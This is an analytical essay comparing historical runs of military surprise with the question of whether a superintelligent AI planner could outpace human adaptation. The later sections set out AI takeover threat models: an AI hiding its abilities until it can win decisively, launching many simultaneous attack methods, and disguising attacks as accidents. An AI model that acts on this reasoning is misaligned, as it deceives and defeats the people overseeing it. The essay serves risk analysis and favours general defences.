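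Fabius found a countermeasure within weeks of Trasimene. It was so unpopular that Rome did not accept it until a year later, after its worst defeat.

### Napoleon and the plan to avoid him

In the autumn of 1805 an Austrian army under Karl Mack waited at Ulm, in southern Germany, for the French to come through the Black Forest. French cavalry feinted there while Napoleon's main force circled north and came in behind Mack, who surrendered on October 20. Six weeks later, at Austerlitz, Napoleon gave up the high ground and made his right wing look weak. When the Austrians and Russians left the heights to attack it, he broke through their thinned centre. In October 1806 he moved through the forests of Thuringia fast enough to outflank the Prussian army, and the French beat it in two battles on the same day, at Jena and Auerstedt.

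In all three campaigns, Napoleon divided his army into corps, each with its own infantry, cavalry and guns. The corps marched by separate roads and came together to fight. Prussia had almost a year to study Ulm and Austerlitz before its own defeat, but it had not fought France since 1795 and changed little.

Napoleon's enemies changed their armies after losing to him. Austria adopted corps of its own, and Prussia opened officers' careers to commoners and trained more reservists. At Austerlitz, before these reforms, the French had lost about 9,000 men and their enemies at least three times as many. In May 1809 the Austrians defeated Napoleon at Aspern-Essling, near Vienna, and when he beat them at Wagram six weeks later, each side lost more than 30,000. Austrian reform only partly explains these results, because many of Napoleon's best troops were in Spain by then.

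In 1812 the Russians retreated from Napoleon for months, and he lost most of his army of about half a million men. The following July, Russia, Prussia and Sweden met at Trachenberg, in Silesia, and agreed on a rule for fighting him. An army that met Napoleon in person would fall back, while the others attacked his marshals and supply lines. Austria, which joined the war in August, had been working on a similar plan. Sweden's crown prince, Charles John, played a main part in drawing up the Trachenberg rule. He had served as a French marshal under his original name, Jean-Baptiste Bernadotte, and knew how Napoleon worked.

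The next few weeks were a rough test of the Trachenberg plan, under which the Allied armies were to avoid battle with Napoleon himself and attack his subordinates. Between August 23 and September 6, 1813, four French commanders lost battles at Großbeeren, the Katzbach, Kulm and Dennewitz. In the same two weeks the main Allied army broke the rule and attacked Dresden. Napoleon arrived to defend the city, and the Allies lost about 38,000 men to his 10,000. Dresden came six weeks after the Trachenberg meeting, so it can't have been one of the defeats that led to the plan, as some accounts claim.

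When the Allies fought Napoleon's subordinates, they benefited from his absence, but they could also choose battles where the odds were good. At Großbeeren they had 32,000 men against 18,000. But they also had many more men than Napoleon at Dresden, and they still lost badly. In October they brought well over 300,000 men to Leipzig, where he had about 200,000, and drove him out of Germany.

Nearly eight years after Ulm, Napoleon could still surprise his enemies, but he could no longer win a war by doing so. In February 1814 he beat parts of a Prussian and Russian army four times in five days, but the Allies fell back only for a while before marching on Paris. In June 1815 he moved between the British and Prussian armies before they had gathered their forces, but lost at Waterloo three days later.

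### Soviet deception in the summer of 1944

The Red Army needed surprise less than Hannibal did. It had about 1.7 million men for its attack on Belorussia (now Belarus) in June 1944, twice the German strength, and ten times as many tanks and assault guns. But greater numbers had not kept its losses down in 1943. Glantz (1990), in *The Nature and Contemporary Implications of Soviet Military Strategy*, explains that the Soviets often hid the details of an attack that year, but the Germans could still work out which part of the front mattered most. In 1944 the Soviets also hid which part mattered most.

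The Soviets had attacked through Ukraine all winter, so the Germans expected more of the same. *Soviet Operational Deception* (Armstrong, 1988) describes how the Soviet command encouraged this belief by leaving three tank armies in western Ukraine as a bluff and staging false preparations near both ends of the front. In late May the Germans noticed some activity in Belorussia, but they still expected the main attack further south, where they were ready for it. The real offensive began on June 23, and the German army group there lost at least 300,000 men.

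This deception made the next attack harder. Ivan Konev, the Soviet commander in western Ukraine, had to attack three weeks later in the area the Germans had been watching all spring. The Germans had dug several lines of trenches and laid minefields up to 24 kilometres deep. Konev could not hide that an attack was coming, so he tried to hide where his tanks were.

He planned to strike towards Lvov and also further north, while pretending to gather tanks in the south. One of his armies set out 453 dummy tanks and 568 dummy guns, along with field kitchens. In another, soldiers spread out along the roads at night and switched on flashlights when a German aircraft came over, to imitate a column of vehicles. Then they drove a few kilometres by truck and did it again. Meanwhile the 1st Guards Tank Army, with about 346 tanks and assault guns, moved some 225 kilometres north in the dark.

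Armstrong checked the results against German maps and found that hiding the real tanks had worked much better than displaying false ones. The Germans never marked the dummy tank armies on their maps. But as late as July 10 they showed the 1st Guards Tank Army in the south, although it had reached the north by July 7. They put it in the right place only on July 18, the day after it began driving through a gap in their front. Armstrong suggests that the dummies may have raised enough doubt to keep real tank armies in the wrong place on the maps, but the Germans might have made the same mistake without them.

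The deception continued during the battle. One brigade of the tank army attacked in a different direction, and the Germans marked it on their maps as having 100 tanks, about twice its normal strength. They then expected the tank army to turn south towards Lvov, so they put three divisions in its way. The tank army kept going west and had crossings over the Vistula, in Poland, by the end of July.

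The Germans had seen this method before. In October 1943 a Soviet tank army had secretly moved about 200 kilometres from one bridgehead near Kiev to another, leaving dummy tanks and working radio stations behind, and German intelligence was four days late in following it. The Germans had also learned from earlier Soviet attacks. Before Konev's offensive, one corps apparently pulled most of its men out of the front line so that the opening bombardment would miss them, and two panzer divisions drove back part of the attack on Lvov. But a defender who knows that the enemy hides its tanks still doesn't know where they are, so the Soviets could repeatedly surprise the Germans with the location of the main attack.

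It also took few troops. By the Soviet army's rule of thumb, one real company could imitate a division with about 100 dummy tanks and assault guns and some dummy guns and vehicles.

The third large offensive struck Romania on August 20. According to Glantz, each offensive drew German reserves away from the next, and the Soviets hid and timed the movements of their own reserves so well that the Germans could not counter them, even if part of a deception failed. The Red Army suffered about 289,000 casualties in western Ukraine and about 67,000 in Romania, while German losses were around 140,000 to 150,000 in each. Romania changed sides within days, which explains much of the difference in Soviet casualties. The figures therefore do not prove that repeating surprise reduces the attacker's losses, but they show no sign that surprise was becoming less effective.

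The Red Army stopped at the Vistula in Poland, far ahead of its supplies. It attacked again there in January 1945, after fighting to the north and south had drawn German reserves away, and kept attacking until Germany surrendered. That August it surprised Japan in Manchuria after secretly moving almost 700,000 men up to 9,000 kilometres by rail.

### Israel against Hezbollah and Iran

Israel surprised Hezbollah several times within ten days in September 2024. The two had been exchanging fire for nearly a year, so Hezbollah was already on its guard. It had given many members pagers because it feared that Israel could track mobile phones. Israeli intelligence had secretly arranged to supply the pagers, which contained explosives. On September 17 thousands of pagers blew up at once, and on September 18 hundreds of walkie-talkies did the same. The explosions killed 42 people, at least 12 of them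 civilians, and injured more than 3,000. A Hezbollah official said the injuries had put 1,500 fighters out of action.

Like Rome's deep formation at Cannae, the pagers were a precaution against an earlier danger, and they gave the attacker a new opportunity. Israel then repeated the trick with walkie-talkies, which worked because Hezbollah could not collect and open every radio in a day. If Israel had waited a week, hardly anyone would still have been carrying one.

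Losing safe communications also gave Hezbollah's commanders more reason to meet in person. On September 20 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in Beirut where leaders of Hezbollah's elite Radwan force were meeting. A week later Israel dropped more than 80 bombs on the group's underground headquarters and killed Hassan Nasrallah, its leader for 32 years. Israel had killed another senior commander in Beirut in July, so bombing leaders there was not a new method either. It kept working because Hezbollah could not find out how Israel was locating its leaders, just as the German navy failed to discover that Britain was reading Enigma.

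Israel had spent years preparing these attacks, and the explosive devices could surprise Hezbollah only once. Hezbollah's forces in southern Lebanon kept fighting after Israeli troops invaded on October 1, and in late November they fired about 250 rockets and other projectiles at Israel in a single day. A ceasefire took effect on November 27. Hezbollah had lost most of its senior leaders by then, but the fighting stopped too soon to show whether the group had become harder to surprise.

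On June 13, 2025, Israel attacked Iran, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman. Its aircraft struck nuclear sites, air defences and commanders' homes, while agents launched drones from inside Iran. Ukraine had used the same tactic in Russia 12 days earlier, in Operation Spiderweb. Israel killed Mohammad Bagheri, the chief of staff of the armed forces, and Hossein Salami, the head of the Revolutionary Guards. Iran began firing ballistic missiles at Israel within a day and continued until a ceasefire on June 24.

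Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, during an open crisis. They killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the men who had replaced Bagheri and Salami. Iran had not learned how to protect its leaders at the start of a war, despite having had eight months to do so. But it could still fire at Israel and American allies in the region, so its armed forces evidently depended less on those leaders than Israel may have hoped.

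### The campaigns compared

The table adds Germany's attacks from 1939 to 1941 and Japan's opening offensive to the campaigns above.

| Campaign | Surprises | Time between them | Method | What the victim changed in between | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hannibal, 218–216 BC | 3: Trebia, Trasimene, Cannae | 6 months, 13 months | New each time | Avoided battle, then sent a larger army to fight in the open | Rome refused large battles |
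| Napoleon, 1805–1806 | 3: Ulm, Austerlitz, Jena | 6 weeks, 10 months | Same organisation, new plans | Little, and Prussia was a new victim | Enemy reforms, losses in Russia, more enemies and the 1813 plan |
| Germany, 1939–1941 | 4: Poland, Norway, France, Soviet Union | 7 months, 1 month, 13 months | Mostly tanks and aircraft, in new places | Little, and most victims were new | Distance, winter and Soviet reserves, with adaptation later |
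| Japan, 1941–1942 | 2: Pearl Harbor, Philippine airfields | Hours | Different | Almost nothing | Its enemies were now at war; codebreaking and carrier losses then stopped its advance |
| Soviet Union, summer 1944 | 3: Belorussia, western Ukraine, Romania | 3 weeks, 5 weeks | Repeated in new places | Deepened some defences and moved reserves | Supply problems in Poland, then German surrender |
| Israel against Hezbollah, 2024 | 4 attacks: pagers, radios, two on leaders | 1, 2 and 7 days | Two methods, each used twice | Almost nothing | No more devices, then a ceasefire |
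| Israel against Iran, 2025–2026 | 2 opening attacks, the second with the United States | 8 months | Largely repeated | Replaced its dead commanders | A ceasefire interrupted it for 8 months |

The number of surprises depends on how one counts. Counting the pagers and radios as a single attack gives Israel three surprises against Hezbollah. One could also leave out Jena, where speed and better organisation probably mattered more than anything the Prussians failed to foresee.

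The short gaps in 1941, 1944 and 2024 left the victims little time to adapt. American troops in Tunisia took five weeks to recover from a defeat even though its causes were fairly simple, while the German army in 1944 had only three weeks to find out where several hundred tanks had gone. Germany and Napoleon waited longer between surprises, but they usually attacked a country that had not yet faced the method. New victims could read about earlier attacks, but this seems to have helped them surprisingly little.

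Repeating a surprise against the same victim after a long gap was rarer. Hannibal did it by changing his method, and Israel did it by using intelligence that Iran could not trace. Germany did it in 1942, a year after invading the Soviet Union. By then Soviet leaders expected Germany to attack, but they could still be misled about where. Glantz describes how the Germans pretended to prepare another attack on Moscow. The Soviets kept their strongest defences there, and the Germans struck in the south.

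### When adaptation ended the run

Hannibal's case is the clearest. He stayed in Italy for 13 years after Cannae with an army that could still win battles, so distance and exhaustion alone cannot explain why he never had another victory on that scale. Rome had stopped giving him the opportunity. The Allies did much the same to Napoleon in 1813, but he had also lost an army in Russia, and Austria and Sweden had joined his enemies. Without those setbacks, he might have been able to chase a retreating army and still protect his marshals.

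A victim can refuse battle without understanding the attacker's next trick, as Fabius could avoid a defeat like Cannae without foreseeing it. But refusing battle requires space to retreat into and allies who will tolerate the damage. France in 1940 had too little time to retreat and regroup. A government whose leaders are the target can only hide them.

Germany's run of surprises ended outside Moscow in December 1941, long before the Red Army could reliably halt an armoured offensive. Glantz attributes the Soviet recovery partly to the weather and German overextension. He also says Japan's war with the United States let the Soviet Union move reserves from the Far East to Moscow. But the Soviet counteroffensive began on December 5, two days before Pearl Harbor, so Japan's attack could have helped only in its later stages.

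The Soviet series of surprises in 1944 and 1945 ended because Germany surrendered. Supply problems had interrupted it, but the Germans never found a general way to counter it. The ceasefire with Hezbollah is harder to classify. Israel had used up its explosive devices and Hezbollah would certainly have checked any new ones, but Israel could have continued attacking leaders. The ceasefire with Iran also left Israel able to attack leaders, and it did so eight months later.

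### The campaigns that nobody remembers

These campaigns are famous because the surprises worked, which makes them a poor guide to how often a second or third surprise succeeds. If half of all attempts at surprise succeeded, and one success made the next no easier or harder, then 12 or 13 out of 100 commanders who each tried three times would succeed every time. There have been many more than 100 military campaigns, so a handful of runs like Hannibal's could occur even if no commander had a special talent for surprise.

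Comparing only campaigns that produced several surprises makes repeated surprise look easier than it is. It leaves out commanders whose second surprise failed, who are remembered for one surprise or forgotten. It also leaves out cases like the Ardennes, where Germany surprised the American army in December 1944 but had nothing comparable to follow it with, and by the end of January had lost the ground it gained. Historians rightly treat the Ardennes attack as a single failed offensive.

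Quick victories distort the comparison in another way. Poland and France fell within weeks, so nobody can say how soon they would have learned to stop German tanks. A historian who leaves them out will study only victims that survived long enough to adapt, and may conclude that victims always do. Counting them as cases in which surprise never faded would overstate how long it lasts. Ablon and Bogart could allow for exploits that were still secret when their study ended, because they had one group's nearly complete stock.

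Historians have no list of attempted surprises. To make one, they would have to take every campaign in some period that opened with a successful surprise and record whether the attacker tried another against the same enemy within a year, and whether it worked. Attempts that defenders noticed in time would be the hardest to find, because an attacker who sees that the enemy is ready may call off the attack and never mention it.

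## Whether a superintelligent planner could outrun adaptation

Even the best human commanders seldom surprised an enemy more than three or four times in a row. Some writers on AI expect a superintelligent planner to do so many more times, because it could invent new methods faster than its victims learned to counter the old ones. That speed would help only if each method remained partly effective until the next was ready, and if victims learned little from it about how to stop the next one.

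### The arithmetic of chaining

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much speed could help the attacker. Suppose each surprise gives the attacker an advantage of *a*, in any suitable unit, which halves every *h* days as the victim adapts. The attacker produces a new surprise every *d* days, and the advantages add together.

When the next surprise comes, a fraction q = 2^(−d/h) of the last one's advantage is left. Just after each surprise, the attacker's total is therefore a, then a + aq, then a + aq + aq², and so on. It approaches a limit of

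a/(1 − q) = a/(1 − 2^(−d/h)).

When *d* equals *h*, the peaks approach 2*a*, and the total falls back toward *a* before each new surprise. When *d* is three times *h*, the peaks approach 1.14*a*, because seven-eighths of each advantage is gone before the next surprise.

The victim may also become harder to surprise in general. Suppose this hardening makes each surprise worth r times the last. All the surprises together then add at most a/(1 − r), however quickly they come, which is 5a if r is 0.8. In a drawn-out chain the attacker never has the whole 5a at one time, because early surprises fade while later ones are still arriving. Just after surprise number n, the total is

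a(rⁿ − qⁿ)/(r − q),

as long as r and q differ.

| Time between surprises | Limit of the peaks without hardening | Highest peak when r is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3h | 1.14a | 1.00a |
| h | 2.00a | 1.30a |
| h/2 | 3.41a | 1.72a |
| h/10 | 14.93a | 3.06a |

Producing surprises every h/10 days instead of every h days multiplies the peak total by more than seven without hardening, but by less than two and a half with it. Hardening also makes the total eventually decline even if the surprises continue. With a surprise every h days and r at 0.8, the total peaks at the second surprise and falls to about 0.35a by the tenth.

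Small differences in speed can matter a lot if the attacker needs some minimum advantage to win anything lasting. Suppose it needs an advantage of 3a to take the enemy's capital. Without hardening, an attacker with a new surprise every 0.6h days never reaches that, but one with a new surprise every 0.5h days reaches it on its seventh surprise.

In practice, two methods used together can achieve more or less than the sum of their separate effects. If both exploit the same weakness, they may achieve little more than one would alone. But one method can also make another more effective, as when the loss of pagers and radios gave Hezbollah's commanders more reason to meet in person, where Israel could bomb them. Adaptation is also less smooth than a half-life suggests, since a method may work for months and then fail within weeks.

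### What greater intelligence would change

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. MIRI's *The Problem* compares such an AI to, at least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. In a week they would do nearly 200 years of thinking. MIRI calls this 200 years of scientific progress, but concedes that the scientists could not necessarily develop technology 10,000 times faster, because new technology often needs rounds of testing.

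Suppose people need 300 days to prepare a new method, 180 for design and 120 for testing and production. A planner that thinks 10,000 times faster would cut the design work to 26 minutes. Testing and production would still take 120 days, so the planner would prepare the method only two and a half times as fast as people.

MIRI replies that a clever planner would need fewer tests. Google's programmers try several designs a day because their tests are cheap, while engineers who build space probes plan carefully and rely on simulations. A mind that thinks very fast would find every test slow, so it would plan and simulate like the space engineers. It would also favour very small machines, which can run experiments much faster than large ones.

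This is a good reason to expect less testing, but the comparison works best where the physics is well understood. Engineers have equations that predict a probe's path very accurately, but nobody has equations that accurate for how an army or a frightened government will react.

A planner could also shorten the gap between surprises without speeding up any single project. If each method takes 120 days to develop and twelve are always in progress, a new one can be ready every ten days. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs no cleverer than people could still come to outnumber them and control more resources. AIs in such numbers could run many projects at once if they had enough laboratories and factories. But an attacker that outnumbered its opponents so heavily would also depend less on surprise.

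In the first weeks of a war, a stockpile of prepared methods matters more than the speed of developing new ones. Israel had spent years preparing the explosions and air strikes that hit Hezbollah over a span of ten days. A planner that had secretly prepared 30 methods could use one a day for a month, even if each had taken a year to develop. The speed at which it could develop more would limit it only after the stockpile ran out.

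Greater intelligence could also make each surprise last longer. The US Navy was slow to counter Japan's best torpedo partly because officers blamed the torpedo's hits on mines and submarines. A very capable planner would presumably look for methods that victims would mistake for accidents or for someone else's work. It could also choose methods with little in common, so that a defence against one would not help against the others. But it could not control how much the victim had already done to protect itself in general.

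### Many surprises at once

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the 2025 book by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares argues that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, threatening humanity's survival. MIRI expects such an AI to hide its abilities until it can win decisively. It could prepare many approaches and use them simultaneously, and "only one of them needs to work". MIRI adds that people might foresee a hundred possible methods and still miss most of them.

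An attacker who uses several surprises at once doesn't need to outrun adaptation, because the victim has no time to harden between them. In the calculation above, five equal surprises on the same day give the attacker 5a, the same total as an endless series when r is 0.8. The victim's specialists also have to deal with five unfamiliar problems at the same time. If a team needs ten days to counter each method and can work on only one at a time, it finishes the last countermeasure on day 50.

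Simultaneous surprises also fade together. An attacker who starts with 5a and needs 3a has enough for only about 0.74h days. If h were five weeks, roughly as long as American troops in Tunisia took to recover from Sidi Bou Zid, that would be about 26 days. The attacker would have to win something lasting in that time, because it would have no surprises left. It also couldn't use what it learned from one method to improve the next, whereas Hannibal had learned from two battles against the Romans before Cannae.

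A second calculation, also with invented numbers, shows the appeal and the risk of preparing many methods. Suppose each method has a 10 percent chance of succeeding, independently of the others. The middle column of the table gives the chance that at least one works. The right-hand column adds a 5 percent risk, for each method prepared, of exposing the whole plan before it starts.

| Number of methods | Chance of success if the plan stays secret | Chance of success with a 5% risk of exposure per method |
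|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 32% |
| 10 | 65% | 39% |
| 20 | 88% | 31% |
| 40 | 99% | 13% |

With that risk of exposure, the attacker does best with ten or eleven methods. If the risk is only 1 percent, the best number is about 23 and the chance of success rises to 72 percent. MIRI would presumably put the risk even lower for a superintelligent planner. Nobody has observed such a planner, so no evidence can settle the figure. Exposure also does not always save the victim, as Israel's dismissal of the Hamas plan shows.

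The table also assumes that the methods succeed or fail independently. Methods that depend on the same computers, factory or false belief may fail together, so having 20 of them may be little better than having one.

The odds that any single method would work are even harder to judge. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's "best wild guess" that a superintelligent AI would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. It replies that this is probably not so simple. It points out that the early chapters of their book argue that AI models are too complex for people to design them to behave predictably, and that living things are complex too. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a much better designer might succeed where humans can't. That is possible, but it doesn't support a figure of one week, or any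 other figure. Lawfare's review of the book treats it as an open question whether a hostile AI would defeat humanity.

### Plans that depend on how people react

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accepted that AI would surpass people at engineering, hacking and much of science, but doubted that it would gain a similar advantage in strategy over several years, because the world is too unpredictable. Advanced weather models forecast the next few days far better than simple ones, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast looks further ahead. Similarly, they argued, extra intelligence adds less to a plan the further ahead the plan looks.

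They support this with Swedish army entrance tests. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored 1.2 above. The executives earned about three times as much as the doctors, so companies evidently pay for something besides the ability the tests measure. This is weak evidence about AI, because the scores cover only the human range, and people become executives for many reasons.

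The argument from unpredictability is more convincing, and it counts mainly against a long series of surprises planned in advance. Suppose each of five surprises depends on how the victim reacts to the one before, and the planner predicts each reaction correctly 80 percent of the time. The plan then has about a 33 percent chance of going as expected.

But a planner does not have to decide everything at the start. MIRI points out that the chess program Stockfish changes its plan immediately when an opponent gets in its way. Hannibal probably did not know in 218 BC that Rome would deepen its infantry formation, but he exploited it two years later. Unpredictability is also less of an obstacle when the surprises are simultaneous, because the planner needs only one good prediction about the victim.

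A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI needs only one long plan that people cannot match. That is true, but the AI would have to recognise the plan before trying it. If the world is as unpredictable as Barak and Edelman think, a brilliant plan and a poor one may be hard to tell apart until somebody tries them.

Barak and Edelman also argue that one should compare a hostile AI with people who have their own AI tools. Those tools would not need long-term goals. They could, for example, produce software with a mathematical proof that certain kinds of break-in are impossible. Checking such a proof is usually much easier than finding it, so people could rely on work they could not have done themselves.

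In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but still count as normal technologies. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will take decades and says the world is "on track" in preparing for catastrophic risks, though it has work to do. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

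Slow adoption may even favour an attacker. A new weapon only has to spread through the organisation that uses it, while a defence may have to reach millions of computers or every town in a country. Some owners have left computers unpatched for years after a fix was available. If AI spreads slowly, it could speed up attacks before it speeds up most defences. This is a good reason to follow Narayanan's advice that policymakers improve resilience and help the technology spread.

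### What AI's progress in mathematics shows

The best evidence that AI can make discoveries quickly comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months in 2026. A few years earlier, people had mocked the leading models because they could not reliably multiply numbers. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

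Suppose, for illustration, that a similar wave of discoveries let an attacker produce surprises ten times as often, reducing d from 3h to 0.3h. The peaks in the first calculation would then approach 5.3a instead of 1.14a. With r at 0.8, the highest peak would be 2.1a instead of 1.0a.

But mathematicians don't face an opponent. djbinder contrasts mathematics with Go, in which people compete with one another, and observes that "once a theorem is proven it stays proven". A method of attack, however, can stop working as soon as the enemy understands it. Defenders can sometimes make lasting progress too, because a flaw they have properly removed from a program does not come back when the attacker finds a new idea.

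Failure also matters much less in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October 2026, after giving its model about 4,000. Each result took the model about three hours on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. The model could fail on more than 90 percent of the problems without harm, because a failed proof does not make the next problem harder. A planner whose attacks failed that often would give its victims thousands of failed attacks to learn from.

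Mathematicians can also check a proof without acting on it. Of the 372 results, 42 percent came with a complete proof that the computer program Lean can verify. OpenAI still had to withdraw three proofs and repair 14 others within days, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics. A planner could similarly test some methods in private, for instance by running an exploit on its own copy of a program, but it couldn't test a whole country's response that way.

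AI has also learned very quickly in games against an opponent. MIRI notes that AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, was better than any human player after three days. But Go has fixed rules and no hidden information, and the program could play against itself as many times as needed. Barak and Edelman point out that a game-playing program can go back to an earlier position and try a different move, which nobody can do in the real world.

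Turning a discovery into something useful takes further work. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical uses for any of OpenAI's October results, though he has no doubt that some will follow once people understand the new ideas. A superintelligent AI might understand and apply its own results much sooner than mathematicians can, but it would still have to build what it thought of.

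### Secret weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is more like war than most mathematics is, because someone can profit by keeping a discovery secret. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic systems that internet security relies on. These flaws come from the mathematics behind the systems, so they were there long before anyone noticed them.

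The companies told the American government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the American standards agency. Those standards rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that both companies had expected to finish moving to them in several years, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with their most important systems done sooner.

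This supports part of the case that AI could create surprises. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, but AI found weaknesses that those people had missed. An attacker who found them could have kept them secret and used them.

It also suggests that such a secret may not last. Two companies made such discoveries within months of each other, though they may not have found the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI warn that other laboratories are advancing too. Rivals would be less likely to find a planner's secrets if it were far ahead of every other AI. If several groups have models of similar ability, each is likely to find some of the others' secrets.

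Defenders were fortunate that a replacement already existed. Cryptographers had spent years designing it to resist quantum computers, and it happened to avoid these weaknesses too. Even so, two rich and well-informed companies may need up to seven months after their announcement to finish installing it, and most organisations will probably take longer. Faster research can do little to speed up installation.

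New defences can have weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum system for digital signatures. It also reported a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use at the time, so designers could learn from the attack on HAWK before anyone relied on the system.

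*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on a cryptography blog, explains that the HAWK attack was easy to confirm because it ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the system and anyone could check that it recovered real keys. The AES result was subtler and still required human experts. Defenders who receive many reports like the AES one could fall behind even if the reports are correct.

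In the December announcement, the companies also revealed to other governments and criminals that current systems contain weaknesses AI can find, and which standards are not affected. But they could not have persuaded other organisations to hurry without disclosing this. The episode can't show how long defenders need after such a discovery, because the discovery dates are secret.

### Narrow and general defences

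A software fix or a noisemaker towed behind a ship protects against one method of attack, while backups, dispersal and isolation reduce the harm from many, including ones nobody has seen. Backups replace what an attack destroys, dispersal spreads people and equipment over many places, and isolation keeps a failure in one system from reaching others.

Only general defences help much against unfamiliar methods that are all used on the same day. In the first calculation, a narrow countermeasure makes an advantage fade faster once the victim knows the method, while a general defence can reduce a, the initial advantage from each surprise. An attacker that needs 3a would get 5a from five simultaneous surprises. It would still get 4a if the victim correctly guessed one method and blocked it completely, but only 2.5a if the victim's backups and dispersal halved the effect of every method.

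Dispersal also weakens the argument that only one method has to work. Suppose an attack on a control centre succeeds 90 percent of the time. If a country has one centre, the attacker has a 90 percent chance of shutting down the service. If ten independent centres can each keep the service going, the attacker has to disable all ten, and its chance falls to 35 percent. This calculation holds only if the centres are independent. If they all run the same software, one flaw may disable them together.

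In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, argues for general defences against disease. He was replying to a scenario in which a hostile AI kills nearly everyone. He estimates that cleaner air could reduce the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. He also thinks it very doubtful that a disease could spread around the world unnoticed under constant monitoring.

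Buterin estimates that the defences together would reduce transmission perhaps 10- to 20-fold, and says this would stop even measles. A tenfold reduction would not be enough, because one person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so each case would still lead to more than one new case. The defences would still greatly slow any outbreak, whatever caused it, and give people time to develop a narrow countermeasure such as a vaccine.

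A reply on LessWrong, *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, objects that the best AIs in the scenario are all allied. If people depended on those AIs to develop a crucial defence, the AIs could fail to produce it. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on future inventions, or on AI systems to operate the defences. It matters less for air filters, spare parts and offline records that people have already put in place and can maintain themselves.

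The same objection applies to Barak and Edelman's comparison between a hostile AI and people using AI tools. Tools that do only short, checkable tasks would be harder to turn against their users than a system that runs a whole defence. But people would have to keep checking the work, and an organisation in a hurry may stop.

General defences are also expensive to maintain, even when nobody attacks. Companies connect their systems to save money, so isolating them gives up those savings. A patient planner could wait for people to tire of the expense, as Israel's leaders did after calling up reservists in May 1973. People are more likely to keep up backups and dispersal through a long quiet period if these also protect against fires, storms and ordinary crime.

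### Whether victims would start preparing in time

A superintelligent planner might give no warning, but a weaker AI could reveal the danger first. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as plausible that an AI with superhuman ability at some tasks, such as hacking, but without deep strategic foresight would attempt a takeover with little chance of success. A failed attempt would give people a reason to strengthen their defences and some idea of what to expect.

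Defenders might not adapt even when they have the chance. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Barak and Edelman's essay, *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, predicts that each alarming failure will persuade a few people but leave most unmoved. French commanders likewise dismissed the lesson of Poland in 1939, and Rome still sought a decisive battle at Cannae after two terrible defeats.

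Some preparation has begun. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Their letter called this period a "defenders' window", in which AI could help repair weaknesses that had built up for years. But even a leading AI developer can be slow to respond to a danger it understands well. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that, the week the letter came out, OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

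Researchers could measure some of the quantities in the first calculation by running exercises on isolated computer networks. One team of AI agents would look for new ways into a network while another defended it. Observers would record the time between new methods, how quickly each stopped working, and whether later ones achieved less. Repeating the exercise with each new generation of models would show whether attackers or defenders were speeding up more. These exercises could not show how a superintelligent planner would perform, and they would leave out the factories, voters and frightened officials that can slow either side down.
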